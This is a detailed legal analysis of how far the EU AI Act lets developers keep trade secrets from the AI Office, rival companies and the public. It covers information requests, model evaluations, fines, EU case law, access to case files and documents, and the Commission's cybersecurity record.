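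Waiting can also do permanent harm. A downstream firm might sell a hiring tool for two years without learning about a weakness in the model, and the applicants it wrongly rejected could not recover that time. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The protection of confidentiality in the field of public procurement* (2022) explains that the Court reduced this kind of harm in the Polish case by ruling that the time limit for a new legal challenge could not start until the losing bidder had all the information that the authority had wrongly withheld. That protects a bidder's right to sue, but it would not help people harmed by a faulty product in the meantime. Where safety is at stake, the authority should have the developer disclose the weakness at once and argue about the recipe afterwards.

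## Whether a developer can withhold a trade secret from the AI Office

A developer cannot refuse to give the AI Office a document just because it contains a trade secret. The text of the AI Act already establishes that the Office may see such information, whereas in the credit-scoring case the Court of Justice had to work out who could see the company's allegedly secret information. A developer can still object that a particular request goes too far, and EU courts have ruled on similar objections in competition cases.

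### What the wording of Article 53 implies

Article 53(1)(b), which governs the downstream file, contains a trade-secret reservation, but Article 53(1)(a), which governs the regulator file, does not. The two provisions are adjacent, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. The confidentiality rule in Article 53(7) also suggests that developers cannot withhold trade secrets from authorities, because it covers information that authorities obtain under Article 53, "including trade secrets" in the European Commission's current text. Article 55(3), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, uses the same phrase for models with systemic risk.

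The Code of Practice follows this pattern. In Measure 1.2, which AGORA reproduces, the trade-secret reservation applies to the additional information that signatories give downstream firms, but not to their promise to answer the AI Office.

Other provisions of the Act offer only weak support for withholding a trade secret from the AI Office. Article 78(1) requires authorities to protect trade secrets they have obtained, which presupposes that someone disclosed them. Annex XI allows less detailed documentation when a model is small and low-risk, but not because the information is secret.

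A developer has a better argument under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business but allows proportionate limits on those rights in the general interest. The developer could therefore argue that a particular request for a secret is excessive, but probably could not claim an exemption for all trade secrets.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar claim in *SEP v Commission* in 1994. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, refused to show the Commission its gas contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil. It feared that the contract would reach Dutch officials, since the Dutch state part-owned a competing gas supplier. The Court held that SEP had to hand over the contract. Because the contract was confidential, however, the Commission had to give SEP a chance to go to court before passing it to the Dutch authorities.

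### What the Commission can demand

The Act gives the Commission separate powers to request information and to examine the model itself. *Article 91*, *Article 92* and the implementing regulation of July 2026 set the conditions.

| | Information request (Article 91) | Model evaluation (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission can ask for | The documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and additional information it needs to assess compliance | Access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code |
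| What must come first | Nothing; a "structured dialogue" is optional | Consultation of the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| When it can use the power | To assess compliance, or to help the Scientific Panel with its tasks | When information requests were not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks |
| What the request must state | Legal basis, purpose, information required, deadline, possible fines | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, possible fines |
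| Form | Not specified | A formal decision |

Under Article 91, the Commission can request information that is not in the regulator file. The developer of an open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold is exempt from keeping that file, but the Commission could still ask it to show that its licence qualifies for the exemption. The Commission could also ask where the training data came from, to check the developer's copyright policy. It would struggle to justify demanding the full training recipe, because the Act does not require that developer to document it.

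The word "necessary" in Article 91(1) applies only to additional information. On its own, the paragraph would let the Commission ask for the regulator file without a specific need for it, but Article 78(2) limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary.

The rules on evaluations protect a developer's most valuable secrets somewhat better, at least when the Commission is checking compliance. The Commission cannot start by asking for source code, because it must first find that the answers to its information requests were insufficient. That requirement does not apply when it is investigating systemic risks, so for the most capable models it could go straight to an evaluation, provided it consulted the Board and had a real risk to investigate.

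Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, access to a model can extend to its source code, its weights, the hosting infrastructure and the state of the running system. The European Commission also lists "internal access", and treats employees' access as an example rather than an upper limit. A developer may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters because evaluators could not run thousands of tests if each reply took an hour.

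The article also contains a limit that developers could use. Article 2(2) requires only that access be "appropriate" to the evaluation's objectives, but Article 2(4) describes the elements a developer must make available as those "necessary" to achieve them. If the Commission wants to know whether a model will help someone make a weapon, it can often find out by asking the model questions, so a developer could argue that the weights are unnecessary. That argument would be weaker if the Commission wanted to know whether a thief could easily remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, since testing that properly may require the weights.

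The Commission can use both powers before it opens formal proceedings, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not have refused the October 2026 requests on the ground that no proceedings were open against them.

### What a refusal can cost

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an information request or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

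The same maximum fine applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that leaves its filtering rules out of a reply without saying so therefore takes at least as great a risk as one that refuses openly. An open refusal also lets the Commission respond to the objection, and makes it harder to accuse the developer of deception. The developer remains responsible for the answer even if a lawyer replies on its behalf.

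Competition law lets the Commission threaten a company with a penalty for each day of delay. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but fines are the only sanction it lists. Developers could reasonably argue that the Act doesn't let the Commission impose daily penalties. They would still face a large single fine, and the Commission must take the length of the infringement into account when setting it.

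Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### When a request is too vague

Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU competition investigations, also lets the Commission request information. A binding request under it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Article 91 of the AI Act sets out these requirements in almost the same words. Court rulings on Regulation 1/2003 do not automatically apply to the AI Act, but judges would probably start from them.

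The judgment most favourable to the companies is *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission suspected several cement producers of dividing up markets and coordinating prices. In March 2011 it ordered HeidelbergCement to answer a 94-page questionnaire covering many transactions in 12 member states over ten years. In the decision, the Commission explained its reasons in a few general sentences about restrictions on trade, market-sharing, price coordination and related practices.

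The Court annulled the decision, reasoning that the Commission must explain why it wants information precisely enough for the company and a court to judge whether that information is necessary. The Court allows vaguer reasons early in an investigation, when the Commission knows little. Here the Commission had begun its inspections more than two years earlier and had already sent several requests, so it could have been more specific.

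This ruling applies to the AI Act only with some adjustment. In competition law, the Commission requests information to investigate a suspected infringement, which it must identify. Article 91 refers only to "assessing compliance", so the AI Office can probably make a routine check without suspecting anyone. But a demand for all the records of a model's training "to assess compliance with the AI Act" would have the same defect as the cement questionnaire. By contrast, if the Office asked for chip records to check whether training had passed 10^25 operations, the developer could see why it needed them.

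After a year of compliance dialogues, or once the AI Office had read the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily, a court could expect the Office to say what it still needed to know and why.

A developer that defeats a request because its reasons were inadequate may not keep the secret from the Commission for long. HeidelbergCement won on this ground, and the Court did not decide whether the Commission needed the information. After a similar defeat, the AI Office could send a better-reasoned request for the same filtering rules.

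### When a request asks for too much

Companies have had less success in arguing that the Commission does not need the information. In *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021), also from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission suspected the American chip designer of selling below cost to eliminate a competitor. In March 2017, after sending Qualcomm its formal objections, the Commission demanded more price and cost data and threatened a penalty of €580,000 a day.

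Qualcomm argued that the request went beyond the case and imposed too much work, because it had to go through about 25,000 pages in an external storage facility. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, accepted that the workload might be significant but found it proportionate to the needs of the investigation. It treated the way Qualcomm had organised its records as irrelevant. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal, as IPWatchdog's *Qualcomm Suffers Court Setback in EU Antitrust Case* (2021) reported.

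Under the judgment, the Commission decides what information is necessary. Even if it already has proof of an infringement, it may ask for more to establish the infringement's extent or duration. A court checks only whether the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it made the request, that the information might help it decide whether an infringement had taken place.

Most requests for a developer's safety records would pass that test easily, and so would a request for filtering rules that the developer presents as a safeguard.

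The AI Act may, however, limit authorities more strictly than competition law does. Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to ask for "all necessary information", while Article 78(2) of the AI Act limits authorities to what is *strictly* necessary. A court could read "strictly" as requiring them to choose the less revealing of two documents that would answer the question equally well. For instance, the AI Office might have to accept a record of which dangerous papers a filter missed before asking for the filter itself. This reading is plausible, but it would depart from the courts' usual deference to the Commission.

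In 2020, Meta challenged the breadth of a Commission order to produce every document that three of its executives had written or received and that contained certain search terms. The order carried a potential penalty of €8 million a day. At the hearing, Meta's lawyers compared the Commission to a fishing trawler "hoovering up the whole seabed", Courthouse News reported.

The General Court dismissed Meta's action in May 2023. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, explains that Meta had criticised some search terms as examples of a general problem, but the General Court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presumed that the rest were valid. On the same day, it dismissed a parallel action about Facebook Marketplace that also involved professional secrecy, according to the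 headnote of the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2023).

A developer that objects to a request from the AI Office should therefore address it item by item. A general claim that the request exposes trade secrets would probably fail, but a specific objection might succeed, for example that the Office doesn't need the developer's data mixture to count training operations.

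Meta did win better conditions for handing over some documents. In October 2020 the General Court's president suspended the request until the Commission set up a special procedure for sensitive personal documents unrelated to Meta's business. The Commission then created a virtual data room, where a few investigators would examine those documents with Meta's lawyers present before deciding which to add to the file. Training recipes are business information, so a developer would have no automatic right to the same treatment. It could still propose a data room as a less intrusive way to answer the AI Office's question, and if the AI Office refused without explanation, a court might take that into account when judging proportionality.

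Meta appealed both judgments. In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss the appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). In his view, the Commission does not have to show that each individual document is relevant (Eunews, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, though they usually follow such advice (Foo, 2026, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands*).

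### Privilege, self-incrimination and foreign law

Some objections would apply even to a precise and necessary request. Madden, in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, suggests that legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, may be an exception to the Act's disclosure duties. Article 91 does not mention privilege, but the EU courts treat it as a general principle, so it probably applies.

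EU legal privilege is narrower than many American companies would expect. In *AM&S* (1982), the Court of Justice limited it to communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in Europe, made for the client's rights of defence. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), it refused to extend the protection to communications with in-house lawyers. A memo from a developer's own counsel in San Francisco about whether a model is safe to release could therefore be privileged in an American court but not under EU law. A developer also cannot make an existing test log privileged by emailing it to a law firm.

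A company also has a limited right not to incriminate itself. Under the competition rules quoted in the Qualcomm judgment, the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement, but the company must answer factual questions and supply documents even if they help to prove one. By analogy, the AI Office could ask a developer when it first learned that a model had escaped its test environment, but should not ask it to explain why its response broke the Act.

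Foreign law creates a more awkward conflict. Suppose an American export-control rule forbids a developer to share a model's weights without a licence, and the Commission demands access to them. The developer could not obey both. Article 92 has no exception for this situation, and an exception would be easy to abuse, because a foreign government could shield its companies from the Act by passing a secrecy law.

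Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, raised a similar objection in 2024. The Commission had inspected its Dutch and Polish subsidiaries to look for foreign subsidies and wanted emails held on servers in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from handing them over, but the General Court's president refused to suspend the inspection decision. That was an interim order under another law, so it does not settle how a court would treat a real conflict between the AI Act and foreign law.

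The Commission could avoid some conflicts by testing the model through an API, without transferring the weights. A developer that needs a licence from its own government can also ask for more time. The implementing regulation allows an extension if the developer gives reasons before the deadline and the delay is not likely to harm the investigation.

### The Code's promise of unredacted documents

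Developers that signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code have given up much of their ability to withhold trade secrets from the AI Office. They promise the Office unredacted access to their safety framework, which describes how they manage severe risks, and to a report on each model with systemic risk. They may redact the model reports only where national security laws require it. They may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries of these documents that they publish.

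The exception is narrow because it depends on a law. A developer could use it for the results of classified tests with its own government, but not for an attack method that it merely considers too dangerous to write down. That concern is a reason to send the passage through a secure channel or let officials read it on the developer's premises.

Even if the Code permits a redaction, the AI Office could still formally request the missing passage if it were necessary to assess a systemic risk, because signing the Code is not conclusive proof that a developer complies with the Act. The dispute would then again be about the conflict between EU law and foreign law.

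### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Several EU trade agreements forbid each side from demanding the source code of software owned by the other side's companies. These clauses generally still allow regulators to demand it, though some are clearer about this than others, so they are less of an obstacle to Article 92 than they seem.

The agreement with New Zealand lets regulators inspect source code to check compliance with their laws, provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure. The agreement with the United Kingdom has an exception for regulators that protect public safety online, which would cover some AI Office investigations but perhaps not a check of a copyright policy. The agreement with Japan has specific exceptions only for courts, competition authorities and intellectual property, so the Commission would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions for purposes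 such as public safety.

A developer probably could not rely on these clauses in court to resist a request. The agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom both state that they give private parties no directly enforceable rights, so the developer would have to persuade its government to raise a dispute. The clauses also protect only companies from the partner country, and most of the largest developers are American or Chinese.

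### How a court could settle the question

The clearest test would come if a developer asked the General Court to annul a request for information that was undoubtedly a trade secret. The court would have to decide whether the lack of a trade secret reservation in Article 53(1)(a) means that developers cannot withhold trade secrets from the AI Office, as it appears to, and how narrowly to interpret "strictly necessary".

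The court would first have to decide whether a developer can challenge a request at all. Competition law distinguishes a simple request, which a company may leave unanswered, from a decision, which binds the company and must mention the company's right to go to court. Article 91 has only one kind of request and does not mention court review. The Commission could argue that a request is only a preparatory step, and that the developer should wait until it is fined before going to court. The better view is that a developer can challenge a request, because it must answer and can be fined for refusing. Otherwise it would have to risk a fine of 3% of its turnover to get a hearing. A demand for access to a model is more clearly open to challenge, since the implementing regulation calls it a decision.

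A company normally has two months, plus ten days for distance, to challenge a request in court. The period for the requests of 24 August 2026 therefore ended in early November, and the period for the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic ends in December. A developer that misses the deadline may be unable to dispute the request later if the Commission fines it for not answering.

Going to court does not suspend the duty to answer unless a judge orders a suspension. Qualcomm supplied its data while its case continued and waited nearly four years for the final judgment, and HeidelbergCement waited five years for its own. A developer that wants to keep a training recipe from the AI Office would therefore need an interim order within weeks. It would have to show that disclosing the recipe to officials in confidence would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

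## Whether rivals or the public can obtain what the AI Office holds

A developer can rarely keep a trade secret from the AI Office, and others can lawfully seek it from the Commission's files in two ways. A developer that the Commission accuses of breaking the Act can ask to see the case file, which may include documents from its competitors. Members of the public, including competitors, can request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the general law on access to the EU institutions' documents.

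Neither access to the case file nor a public request for documents is likely to give a rival a training recipe. An accused company's outside lawyers normally read the case file in full, but its own staff get redacted copies. A public request will probably yield very little while an investigation is running, and the Commission can still redact genuine secrets afterwards.

### Who can read the case file

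Articles 8 and 9 of the Commission's implementing regulation govern the case file. They have applied since 10 August 2026, when the regulation entered into force according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Only the accused developer has a right to see the file, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected infringement. The Commission had not announced any by early December 2026, so nobody is known to have used these rules.

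The developer's own staff receive the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside advisers can read every document in the file without redactions, but only under terms of disclosure that the European Commission sets by decision:

- The developer must name the advisers in advance. They can be lawyers, economists or technical experts, and their number is limited.
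- None of them may be the developer's employee on the date of the decision.
- They may not reveal the contents to anyone who has not signed the terms, which rules out telling their client.
- They may use the documents only in this case and in related proceedings under the AI Act.

The Commission also decides how and for how long the advisers see the documents, and can require them to read the most sensitive ones on its premises. It gives no access to its internal papers or to its correspondence with national authorities and the Scientific Panel.

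The terms are weakest when an adviser changes jobs. An adviser who joins the accused developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must promptly tell the Commission, confirm that they no longer have the documents, and promise to keep the contents secret. But the regulation does not forbid the move, so a technical expert could read how one laboratory tests its models and start work at another the next month. A lawyer who broke the promise could lose the right to practise, but most AI engineers have no professional body that could discipline them.

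In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) proposed a 12-month ban on such moves for the experts who evaluate models for the Commission. He worried that they might be lenient with a future employer. A ban would be at least as appropriate for the accused developer's technical advisers, though it would make them harder to recruit.

### How a company defends its secrets

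An accused developer already knows its own secrets, so the ones at risk in the case file belong mostly to other companies, such as a rival developer, a supplier of licensed data or a downstream firm that complained. These companies are not accused of anything, and may have no lawyer following the case when the Commission writes to them.

Under Article 9, the Commission must tell companies that others may get access to their documents. It can then set a deadline for each company to mark its secrets, say who it wants to keep them from, and justify the claim for each document or part of a document. The company may also have to supply a non-confidential version that replaces each removed passage with a short description. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

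The word "may" matters because the Treaty's duty of professional secrecy still binds officials. They would take a serious legal risk if they released what is obviously a training recipe because a letter arrived two days late. The rule is more likely to hurt a company that marks 400 pages "confidential" without explaining why.

The Commission can also reject a justified claim if it thinks the information is not confidential or sees an overriding interest in disclosure. It must then tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision with a release date at least one week after it notifies the company of the decision. In theory, a rival could obtain the information little more than two weeks after the Commission's first letter.

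A company that voluntarily supplies documents for open proceedings agrees to access under Article 8. The redactions and terms of disclosure still apply, so the company has not consented to publication, but it can hardly object later that the accused developer's lawyers have read its documents.

### The right to go to court before disclosure

The two one-week periods reflect a rule from *AKZO v Commission* (case 53/85), which the Court of Justice decided in 1986. A competitor called ECS had complained to the Commission about the chemicals company AKZO. Stuart's *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission* reports that the Commission gave ECS some documents that AKZO had marked as confidential, and told AKZO four days later.

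The Court annulled the Commission's decision. It held that a complainant must never receive business secrets, since a company could otherwise lodge a complaint just to read a competitor's papers. The Commission may decide whether a document contains such secrets, but before disclosing a document it must hear the company, give reasons, and then leave the company time to go to court. IP Glossary's *AKZO Procedure* describes the routine the Commission had to adopt as a result.

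The ruling is relevant to the AI Act because downstream firms can complain about a developer, and some of them build models of their own. The implementing regulation gives such a firm only a chance to comment before the Commission closes a case that the firm's complaint started, with no right to see the file.

It is doubtful that one week is long enough for the court stage, because the company would need an interim order from the General Court before the release date. The court's president granted such an order in 2013, in a case brought by the glassmaker Pilkington. It stopped the Commission from publishing customer names and product details from a decision on a car-glass cartel, and the Commission lost its appeal. A company would find it harder to show irreparable harm if the only new readers were a few outside lawyers.

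As a further safeguard in competition cases, a hearing officer from outside the investigating team rules on disputes about secrets. The AI Act does not provide for a hearing officer, so the officials who want to use a passage could also decide whether it is secret.

### An example: a rival's evaluation method

Suppose the Commission accuses developer A of testing its model's hacking skills too leniently. To show what careful testing looks like, the Commission cites an answer from A's competitor, developer B, in its preliminary findings. B explains there that it gives its model ten attempts at each of 300 hacking tasks. It wrote the tasks itself, so that they could not have been in any model's training data, and it built software that helps the model plan each attack.

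B claims secrecy for the tasks and the software, explaining that they took months to develop and that a rival could copy them in a day. It does not claim secrecy for the number of attempts, because many laboratories publish theirs.

| Reader | What they see of B's answer |
|---|---|
| A's staff | The redacted version, with ten attempts per task visible and a short note in place of the tasks and the software |
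| A's named outside advisers | Everything, unless the Commission makes an exception |
| A downstream firm that complained about A | Nothing |
| The public | Nothing, unless a request under Regulation 1049/2001 succeeds |

A's outside technical expert might notice that the planning software accounts for most of the difference between the two companies' results. The advisers can use that point in A's defence, but they cannot discuss the details with A's engineers, who know A's own tests best. The advisers have a week after getting access to ask the Commission to admit another outside expert. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where the extra access is indispensable to A's right to be heard.

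If the Commission decides that A's engineers need to read about the software, it has to tell B first. B can object within a week and, if the Commission overrules it, ask the General Court to stop the disclosure. B might fail to keep the software confidential if the accusation against A depends on it. It should have a better chance of protecting the 300 tasks, since A can defend itself without a copy of each one.

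B can also ask the Commission to withhold the tasks from A's outside advisers. The Commission may do this in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to the company that submitted the document outweighs the document's importance for the defence. That test does not consider harm to the public, so if one of the tasks contained a working attack on hospital software, B would do better to rely on Article 78's protection of public security.

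Article 9 probably does not protect B's answer, because it covers only information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened. B most likely wrote the answer before the case against A, when the AI Office was checking B's own compliance. The replies to the requests of August 2026, which Mätzler reports were titled "Simple request for information", fall outside Article 9's wording for the same reason, as do the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered before any case existed.

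Article 78 and the Treaty still protect these documents, and the AKZO ruling very likely does too. The Court later extended that ruling to disclosure to national authorities in the SEP case, in a judgment reproduced by Lexploria. But B could not rely on Article 9 for a right to be warned and given a week to object. The Commission could remove the doubt by following Article 9 for every document it adds to a case file, regardless of when it obtained the document.

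### The draft rules for AI systems

The Commission is preparing similar rules for the AI systems it has supervised since the July 2026 amendments, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission published a draft on 12 October 2026, took comments until 9 November, and planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. No news of their adoption had appeared by early December.

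Under both the draft and the rules for models, accused companies can access the full file only through outside advisers. The draft, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75d*, provides for "negotiated disclosure", in which the parties first try to agree on the terms and the AI Office imposes them if they cannot. For models, the Commission sets the terms from the start. A company investigated over both its model and its chatbot might therefore negotiate access to the chatbot file but receive fixed terms for the model file, even if many of the documents were the same.

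The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards on file access. It asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, which would help companies in B's position, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits.

It would also help complainants, whose names can be as sensitive as a trade secret. In April, Uuk asked the Commission to make the rules for models treat a complainant's identity as confidential, because a downstream firm that reports its supplier could face higher prices or lose access to the model. The final rules contain no such provision. A firm could still argue that its name is "other confidential information", but it couldn't know in advance whether the Commission would agree.

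### Requests from the public

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, can request documents that an EU institution holds, and they do not have to give a reason. An American laboratory could ask for a competitor's file through an Irish subsidiary.

Anything the Commission releases this way becomes available to everyone under its detailed rules (European Commission, 2024) and goes on a public website. A single successful request would therefore end the secrecy of the document's contents, so this route is much riskier for a developer than the case file.

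Applicants can request only documents that already exist. The Commission has to refuse a journalist who asks how many models have escaped from test environments across the industry if it would need to compile the figure from several companies' replies.

The regulation requires the Commission to refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, or the purpose of an investigation. These two exceptions matter most to developers, but neither applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A third exception, for public security, has no such override, so it is the safest ground for withholding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. If an exception covers only some passages, the Commission should normally release the rest.

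Unless it is clear whether a document can be released, the Commission must consult the company that wrote it and give the company at least five working days to reply. If the company does not reply, the Commission decides on its own. If the Commission wants to release the document over the company's objection, it must wait ten working days after the company acknowledges the notice, so that the company can go to court.

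### What the medicines rulings require

The Court of Justice explained what such an objection must contain in *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (C-175/18 P) and *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA* (C-178/18 P), both decided on 22 January 2020. Two drug companies wanted to stop the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from releasing reports they had submitted to get their products approved. PTC's report described a clinical trial of Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD's covered toxicology studies of Bravecto, which kills fleas and ticks on dogs. Both companies argued that every part of the reports was confidential.

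The agency had blacked out parts of PTC's report, such as batch numbers and the method for measuring concentrations of the drug. It wanted to release most of the rest, including the results.

The companies lost, although the Court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had sided with them. The Court held that a company must explain how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical. General claims that a competitor might misuse the reports were not enough.

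A developer that claimed its whole file with the regulator was confidential would run into the same problem. It would have a good chance if it instead explained that a filter's cut-off score came from months of costly experiments and that a rival could use the number immediately. In one respect its case would be stronger than the drug companies'. EU law stops rivals for several years from relying on an approved medicine's test data to get their own product approved, which limits the damage if the data are disclosed. No similar rule would stop a laboratory from using a published training recipe.

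### Files that the Commission may presume secret

For some investigations, the courts let the Commission refuse a request without examining each document, because it may presume that disclosure would do harm. The applicant then has to show that the presumption does not apply to a particular document or that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Commission does not have to offer a redacted copy either.

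The Court of Justice accepted this presumption for State aid files in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), merger files in *Agrofert* (2012) and cartel files in *EnBW* (2014). EnBW, a German energy company, wanted the file on a cartel of electrical-equipment makers to claim damages from the cartel's members. The Court held that a victim must show why it needs particular documents, and that a general wish to sue does not outweigh the presumption.

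According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, in all these cases the law governing the procedure gives outsiders no right to the file and obliges the Commission to keep it confidential. Those limits would be pointless if anyone could get the same papers with a public request.

In December 2024 the Commission added to its internal rules a list of files it presumes to be secret. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that the list includes procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on large technology companies, although no court had accepted a presumption for either. Its account of the list does not mention the AI Act. This gives applicants little assurance, because Privacy International also found internal guidance under which the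 Commission applies presumptions to some files that the courts have "not (yet)" covered.

EU Law Analysis (2025) argues that general presumptions are legally problematic and deny the public access to much of the Commission's most important work. The campaign group Access Info and two individuals challenged the new rules in court in March 2025 (*Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules*, 2025), and the environmental group ClientEarth followed in September (Agence Europe, *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice*, 2025). If the challengers win, the Commission would have to justify each presumption from the case law alone.

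### The dispute over X's risk report

Neither the Ombudsman nor any court had published a ruling on a request for a developer's AI Act file by early December 2026. The nearest precedent concerns X, formerly Twitter. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their services' risks each year, send the Commission a report, and later publish it with confidential information removed.

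A journalist requested X's first report in September 2023, two weeks after the Commission received it. The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests. It opened an investigation of X that December and later added that disclosure would harm the investigation. It never assessed the report passage by passage for the journalist. X published a redacted version in November 2024.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found in May 2026 that the Commission had committed maladministration, because a report that the law requires a company to publish cannot be presumed secret throughout. The Commission had also argued that it could not judge which passages of X's report were commercially sensitive, and that X might stop trusting it. The Ombudsman answered that making this judgment is part of the Commission's job, and that X must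 by law cooperate or face fines. Her findings are not binding, however, and the Commission had already rejected her recommendation to assess the report individually.

The Commission and the Ombudsman also disagreed about whether the wish to check that a platform obeys the law is a public interest. The Commission called it a private interest. The Ombudsman called it a public one, because the platform's failures can harm society and people need to know the risks before they use it. An applicant whose request appears in AsktheEU's *X's DSA risk assessment* made the same point by comparing the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant.

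### Which precedent fits the AI Act

Competition files are the closer model for documents in an open investigation. The AI Act has both features the Ombudsman identified, since only the accused developer has a right to the file and Article 78 requires confidentiality. The best argument against secrecy in the X case also doesn't apply, because the Act does not oblige a developer to publish its regulator file. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, a court would probably let it presume that the file was secret until the case ended.

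The medicines rulings fit better when the AI Office holds a document as part of routine supervision, such as a safety report that a developer submits under the Code of Practice when it releases a model. Like EMA, the Office would be holding a company's own account of a product it wants to sell, and there would be no investigation for disclosure to disrupt. The comparison is imperfect, because EMA chose to disclose the reports and the Court held only that it did not have to presume them confidential. A developer therefore cannot insist that the Commission presume its report confidential, but the rulings do not stop the Commission from trying to rely on such a presumption.

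It will probably try. The journalist in the X case said the Commission had refused two similar requests where it had not even opened a formal investigation.

Applicants have the best chance when they ask for something narrow that matters to public safety. A request for the number and dates of one company's containment failures, if a single document lists them, would be much harder to refuse than a request for its test logs. Applicants might also obtain energy figures. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in releasing information about emissions into the environment, except where disclosure could harm an investigation. Electricity use is not itself an emission, so an applicant would have to persuade a court that the two are closely enough connected.

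The Commission could make many requests unnecessary by publishing more itself. Uuk asked it to publish a summary of each model evaluation, with trade secrets removed, but the final rules do not require this. For AI systems, Article 75d requires the AI Office to publish the main content of its decisions and the names of the companies. The implementing regulation does not require the same for models, even though the most serious risks the Act covers come from models.

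Applicants can also request a document from a national authority that received it from the AI Office. National law governs the request, and some countries are more open than others. Regulation 1049/2001 requires the authority to consult the Commission unless it is clear whether the document should be disclosed, but leaves the decision to the authority. A developer that wants to protect a filtering rule therefore has reason to ask the AI Office to mark the rule as secret before sending the document, and to send only the part the national authority needs.

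## Whether the AI Office can protect the information from theft

Rivals and foreign governments that cannot lawfully read a developer's documents could try to steal them from the Commission. Hackers broke into the Commission's systems at least twice in 2026. Nobody has publicly reported that they took documents from the AI Office, but the Commission's security record is poor enough that the Office should keep as few copies of developers' documents as it can and should not hold model weights.

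### What a thief would gain

Someone who stole a regulator's file on a model would learn how the developer built it, but would still need the data, chips and engineers to build their own. The damage would be mainly commercial, and it would shrink as the developer moved on to newer methods.

A detailed description of a model's safeguards is more dangerous in the short term, because anyone with an ordinary account could use it to bypass the safeguards, and the victims would mostly be people outside the company. The developer can often fix the weaknesses, but only if it learns of the theft quickly.

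Stolen weights do the most lasting harm. The thief can run the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot watch what it does or close its account, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. No repair reaches the stolen copy. (If the developer has already published the weights, a thief gains nothing by stealing them.)

### The security record of the EU institutions

The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) found that the institutions' overall preparedness was "not commensurate with the threats". Significant incidents, which can take weeks or months to investigate, increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021.

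Of the seven bodies the auditors examined closely, only the Commission had a structured way to check whether its departments followed its IT security rules. But just five departments used the tool for this, so the Commission's IT department could not tell whether the others complied.

The auditors also mentioned an attack on the European Medicines Agency, which is the closest precedent for a theft from the AI Office. In late 2020 hackers broke into the agency and read documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted to get their Covid vaccine approved. Some of the documents later appeared online, altered to undermine trust in vaccines. A thief could harm an AI developer in the same way by publishing a doctored version of its safety tests.

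Regulation 2023/2841 sets common cybersecurity rules for EU bodies. It required each body to set up a system for managing cyber risks by April 2025, assess its own security by July, take protective measures by September and approve a security plan by January 2026. According to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board, which oversees the regulation, the bodies met every 2025 deadline. However, they did not have to report specifically on the September step, which was the one that required actual protection. The Board also cited an estimate that the institutions would need about 75% more cybersecurity staff by 2027, and doubted that they could get them soon.

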